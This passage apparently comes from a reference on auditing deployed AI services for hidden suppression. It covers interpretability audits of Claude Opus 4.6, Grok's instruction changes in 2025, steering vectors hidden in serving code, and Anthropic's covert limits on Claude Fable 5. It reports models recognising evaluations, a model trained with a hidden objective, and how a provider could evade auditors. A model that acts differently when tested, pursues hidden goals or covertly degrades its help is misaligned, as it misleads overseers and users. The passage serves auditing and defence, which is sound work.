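
Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. A black-box test could not have traced the odd answer to its cause.

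The descriptions also help show whether models recognise an audit. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer if any description referred to a test. This happened in more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. It also happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate on evaluations or left it unchanged in all eleven cases where they tried it. An auditor could use the same measure to compare versions of a paired prompt before sending them to a served model, but it is a relative measure and does not give the probability that a model regards a prompt as a test.

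In another experiment, an auditing agent investigated the hidden-objective model from Anthropic's 2025 exercise. Agents with these descriptions could identify the objective without seeing any training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. However, they did not find many more of the individual behaviours that followed from the objective. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer no longer mentioned the objective.

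The main weakness is that the descriptions can include invented details. A description may correctly convey that a text concerns Korean history but name a source that the text never cites. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirming them by other means. The amount of computation required is a further limit. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, and the main training stage for a model with 27 billion weights occupied 16 high-end processors for a day and a half.

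Nobody appears to have used these descriptions to look for suppression. In principle, an inspector could compare the descriptions from just before the model assesses a Verani application with those from just before it assesses a Tolari one. If "audited accounts" recurred in both sets but appeared in only one answer, the model would have represented the fact in both cases and left it out of one answer. But the researchers warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, including the trigger of a planted behaviour.

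### The weights without the serving code

All these inspections examine the model that the inspector loads, which may not be the whole system that answers the public. A weight edit is in the weights file, and earlier sections described ways to find it. But the company's serving software usually adds a steering vector while the model runs, and can keep the vector and its gate in a separate file. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 80 kilobytes, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

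An inspector who received only the weights could run every test in this section and still miss suppression in the deployed service, because the inspector's copy would be unsteered.

| Change | In the weights file? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Yes | Inspection of the weights |
| Steering vector and gate | Usually not | The serving code, or activations recorded while the gate is open |
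| Hidden instructions | No | The full text that reaches the model |
| Output filter | No | Answers recorded before and after the filter |
| Different weights in production | No | A comparison of the inspected copy with the served model |

Even without deliberate changes, a served model can behave differently from the copy that researchers study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an experiment in which a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number and it gave an even one because its instructions rewarded even numbers. They could not reproduce this through Anthropic's public service, apparently because the result depended on the sampling settings.

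The weights still give the inspector a reference model for the comparisons in the previous section. If the company also lets the inspector record activations in the live system, the test becomes much simpler. The inspector sends a prompt, computes what the activations should be from the weights, and subtracts:

h_served − h_computed = αv

At the first steered layer, the difference is the steering vector, apart from small numerical errors. One prompt that opens the gate is enough to recover it, but on any other prompt the difference is zero.

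An inspector who can read the serving code does not need to guess a prompt that opens the gate, because the gate and its threshold are visible in the code even when no prompt has opened it. The inspector must still confirm that the company runs the code it disclosed. Access to the live servers could settle this. Without that access, the inspector can run the disclosed code and weights and compare the answers with the public service's, but this again requires prompts about the right topic.

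## Grok in 2025 and the problem of naming the cause

Outsiders can rarely read a company's serving code, so they usually learn why a chatbot's behaviour changed only if the company tells them. Three times in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI explained a change in the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot it runs on the social network X, and each time it blamed Grok's hidden instructions. Nobody has shown that steering or weight editing played any part, but Grok's answers alone would have been consistent with several causes.

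### Three changes to Grok's instructions

The February incident came closest to suppression. Someone at xAI had told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users found the line by reading Grok's instructions, which xAI left open to view. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported the discovery on 23 February, the same week xAI released Grok 3. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out.

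An auditor who had only Grok's answers would have faced a harder task. They could have asked the same questions about Musk and about another public figure, but even a clear difference between the answers would not have shown whether Grok was ignoring sources about Musk or had failed to find them.

In May, people who asked Grok about a baseball player or a picture of a dog got long replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Users could see that something was wrong without comparing these replies to others. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement from xAI that dates the change to about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler of the *New York Times* documented the replies the same day.

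xAI explained a day later that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It added that someone had circumvented its review process for such changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Grok had already told some users that its instructions required it to treat the claim as real. That fits xAI's account, but models also invent explanations for their behaviour, so nobody could have relied on it. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions from then on and to monitor its answers around the clock.

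The publication of Grok's instructions helped outsiders look for the cause of a reported shift in its answers in July. By 7 July, xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate. Users complained that Grok had moved to the right. Within about a day, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI had pointed to the new instructions as the likely reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

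Later on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that an update the night before had brought back old instructions through outdated code, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers tested the instructions piece by piece and blamed three: not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to reply engagingly, like a human. xAI published this account three days after the posts. Outsiders could hardly have run the same tests, because they did not have the code that brought the old instructions back.

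Musk gave a different explanation the next day in a post that appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model underneath the instructions. Both accounts may be right, since the instructions could have triggered behaviour that Grok had learned from its training data. In that case, fixing either the instructions or the training data might have prevented the posts.

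### Changes that instructions do not explain

One change to Grok still has no confirmed cause. Early in 2025, Grok named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, but in tests that April it no longer did. By then xAI had removed the February instruction, and it said the instructions had not changed since. The Decoder suggests xAI might have adjusted output probabilities or trained the model further. A new model version or different search results could also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such methods.

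A company can also influence a model's answers without instructing the model. In July, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. If that is correct, nobody instructed Grok to favour Musk's views. An audit would still have found a real and consistent lean towards the owner's opinions, which would have looked deliberate from outside.

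The severity of an incident is an equally poor guide to intent. By xAI's account, the worst posts of July were an accident, whereas the milder shift to the right followed from instructions that xAI had written and published. The best evidence of intent came from Musk's public statements rather than Grok's answers. In June, he had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

### Replaying the instructions

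When a company publishes a model's instructions, outsiders can directly test whether those instructions changed its answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's developer service, repeating them with different versions of the instructions xAI had used on X. By the 11 July version, the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion.

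A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The reporters changed only the instructions, so training data is unlikely to explain the whole shift. This test is much stronger evidence about the cause than any number of answers from the public chatbot. It still depends on xAI having published all the text given to Grok, and the return of old lines on 7 July shows that a live system can depart from the intended text. If the shift came from steering instead, an auditor would have no text to replay and would need both the vector and the model.

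### Why the answers fit more than one cause

Camargo's argument from the first section implies that this difficulty is general, and a numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose a model has written "The applicant is" and only three words can follow. As before, P is the original model's probability for each word, and Q is the probability users observe.

| Next word | P | Original score | Shift, log(Q/P) | New score | Q |
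|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.69 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| adequate | 0.30 | −1.20 | +0.51 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| weak | 0.10 | −2.30 | +0.69 | −1.61 | 0.20 |

The company adds the shift to each score before the system draws a word. Adding s to a score multiplies the word's probability by eˢ, and softmax then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

new probability of w = P(w) · e^(log(Q(w)/P(w))) / Σ P(v) · e^(log(Q(v)/P(v))) = Q(w) / Σ Q(v) = Q(w)

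The sum runs over all words v, and the last step holds because the values of Q add up to 1. A different, unaltered model whose own scores are −1.20, −0.69 and −1.61 produces the same three probabilities, so an auditor cannot tell the two systems apart, however many answers they collect.

No finite shift can give a zero-probability token a chance of being chosen, but this matters only if the service discards unlikely tokens before sampling. The same reasoning applies to each later token, with a new shift each time, and therefore to whole answers.

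This does not make the two explanations equally likely. To imitate an arbitrary model on every prompt, a company would have to know Q at every step, which in practice could mean running that other model as well. What the proof implies is that the answers cannot change an auditor's view of which explanation is more likely. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the audit = odds before the audit × P(answers | altered serving layer) / P(answers | different model)

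When both systems produce the same Q, the fraction is 1. If an auditor initially considers biased training data nine times as likely as a hidden shift, and either would produce exactly the observed gap, the auditor should still consider it nine times as likely after a million answers.

The timing of a gap can help identify its cause. A gap that appears overnight probably did not come from old training data, unless the company also replaced the model that night. Camargo argues that a claim such as "this model is biased" is incomplete without the date and the configuration of the service, because the same named model can behave differently from one week to the next.

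### A safeguard that users could not see

Camargo's paper is conceptual and offers no evidence of actual misconduct. Two months before it appeared, Anthropic disclosed a safeguard that worked much as the paper describes. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a 319-page safety document, in which it said the model would give less effective help with developing advanced language models.

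Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage. The limits would be invisible to users and would work "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The last method, which includes LoRA, trains only a small number of parameters. Using steering or fine-tuning this way fits this reference's definition of representation-level suppression, although the target was a technical topic rather than a social group. This makes the threat less hypothetical than Camargo's caveat suggests.

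Readers learned of the safeguard from the document rather than from Fable's answers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a backlash began within hours and that Anthropic soon apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, and the user would see a notice. The later edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which does not specify which of the three methods the company used.

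The safeguard would have been hard to find from outside. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor sampling ordinary requests at random would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including one affected request. The auditor would then have to recognise that the answer was weaker than it should be. Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards, might have served as a reference model, but only a small number of trusted partners could use it. An auditor who already suspected that requests about building language models were affected could have run a paired audit comparing them with equally difficult requests in another field.

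*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard: people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas the company could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner. But hiding a safeguard from attackers also hides it from auditors. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay from the same week, adds that users who noticed worse answers could not have told whether the cause was a wider safeguard or a general decline in quality. They also could not have reported mistaken triggers, so the company would have had less information for correcting them.

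### Does an auditor need to know the cause?

For some purposes, the auditor does not need to name the cause. If a model marks down applications from the Tolari, an invented community, their choirs and clinics lose money whatever the mechanism. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* takes this position on changes over time. Its test does not try to separate their sources, on the grounds that any systematic difference could matter to users "regardless of its origin". Anthropic's reversal supports the argument, since critics succeeded without knowing which method the safeguard used.

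The cause matters when someone has to fix the problem or assign blame. xAI could delete a line of instructions within hours, but a bias learned in training may require new data and a new model. An accusation of deliberate suppression is also far more serious than a finding of unequal treatment. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can make a narrower claim that is much easier to defend, such as that the service treats two groups differently or that it changed after a certain date without notice, and ask the company to explain.

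### When the provider recognises the auditor

Everything so far assumes that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A provider could treat known auditors' accounts differently, and an audit through those accounts would describe a system that ordinary users never see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions that some providers might serve different variants depending on the query. Camargo notes that the same model can behave differently across regions, account types and product tiers. There is no evidence that any provider has done this to mislead an audit.

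A company can run different versions of a model for reasons unrelated to auditors. The May change affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, while the business version ran without xAI's editorial instructions. Someone who monitored only the business version would probably have missed the "white genocide" replies.

Auditors can respond by sending part of the audit through ordinary user accounts in the public product. The accounts should vary in location, age and history, and auditors should assign prompts to them at random. Otherwise personalisation could create a gap between the Verani and Tolari versions that is unrelated to the communities. Spreading the prompts over several weeks makes the audit less conspicuous and shows whether the service changes.

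The auditor can then compare the gap in ordinary accounts with the gap in the known ones, using the same subtraction as for a reference copy. Under the same assumptions, detecting a ten-point difference again takes about 307 applications, each sent in both versions through both kinds of account. Ordinary accounts do not help if the wording reveals the audit, since models can recognise some tests from the prompt alone. Automated testing may also breach a provider's terms of use, which is one reason to seek formal access as well.

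### Evidence that could settle the cause

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Whether that text produces the gap | Unpublished text, steering and weight changes |
| Attestation of the serving system | Whether the declared system was running | Whether the declared system is fair |
| A tamper-evident log of changes | When a change took effect and who signed it | Why they made it |
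| Inspection under law | The mechanism, and perhaps the intent | Anything the inspector cannot demand |

Attestation means that the hardware vouches for the software it is running. The model runs in a protected part of the processor, which measures the software and signs the result with a key that outsiders can check. Camargo writes the signed statement as

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in a file changes. The fingerprints cover the weights θ, the rules I for steering and filtering, the sampling settings S and the serving code C. The time is t. If the company switches on a steering vector on Tuesday, H(I) will differ from Monday's value. The auditor then knows that the rules have changed but not how, so the company can keep its methods secret from the public while an authorised reviewer examines them.

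This formula does not list hidden instructions separately, although they were what changed in Grok. Camargo's longer proposal, a manifest for each deployed system, includes separate fingerprints for hidden instructions and for the documents the model retrieves. Attestation also covers only the machine that produced it, so users would need a way to check that their own requests went there. A valid signature does not show that the rules are acceptable, since a company could truthfully attest to a system that suppresses the Tolari.

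A log of changes would also record who changed the instructions and when, provided that each entry is signed and nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. It would have been useful to xAI in May, when someone bypassed the company's review and changed the instructions at 3:15 in the morning. An investigator would still need internal messages or testimony to learn the person's motive.

Only an inspection with legal force could obtain such records from an unwilling company. Camargo's discussion of European law deals mainly with whether suppression is illegal, rather than with what an inspector may demand. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain manipulative or deceptive techniques when they distort people's behaviour and cause harm under conditions set out in the law. Camargo does not think hidden steering automatically meets those conditions, because the effect on any one person may be tiny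 even if the total across millions of users is large. The Digital Services Act requires transparency about the systems online platforms use to recommend content. Camargo offers it as a model for future rules on chatbots and does not claim that it already obliges companies to disclose steering.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX told the White House in December 2026 that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The terms are still vague. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. Suppression is a different problem, because the model is doing what the company intended.

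An auditor with access to the serving code could still look for steering vectors and gates, if the contract allowed it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The five commitments Stan lists do not include searching for suppressed topics or publishing the auditors' findings.
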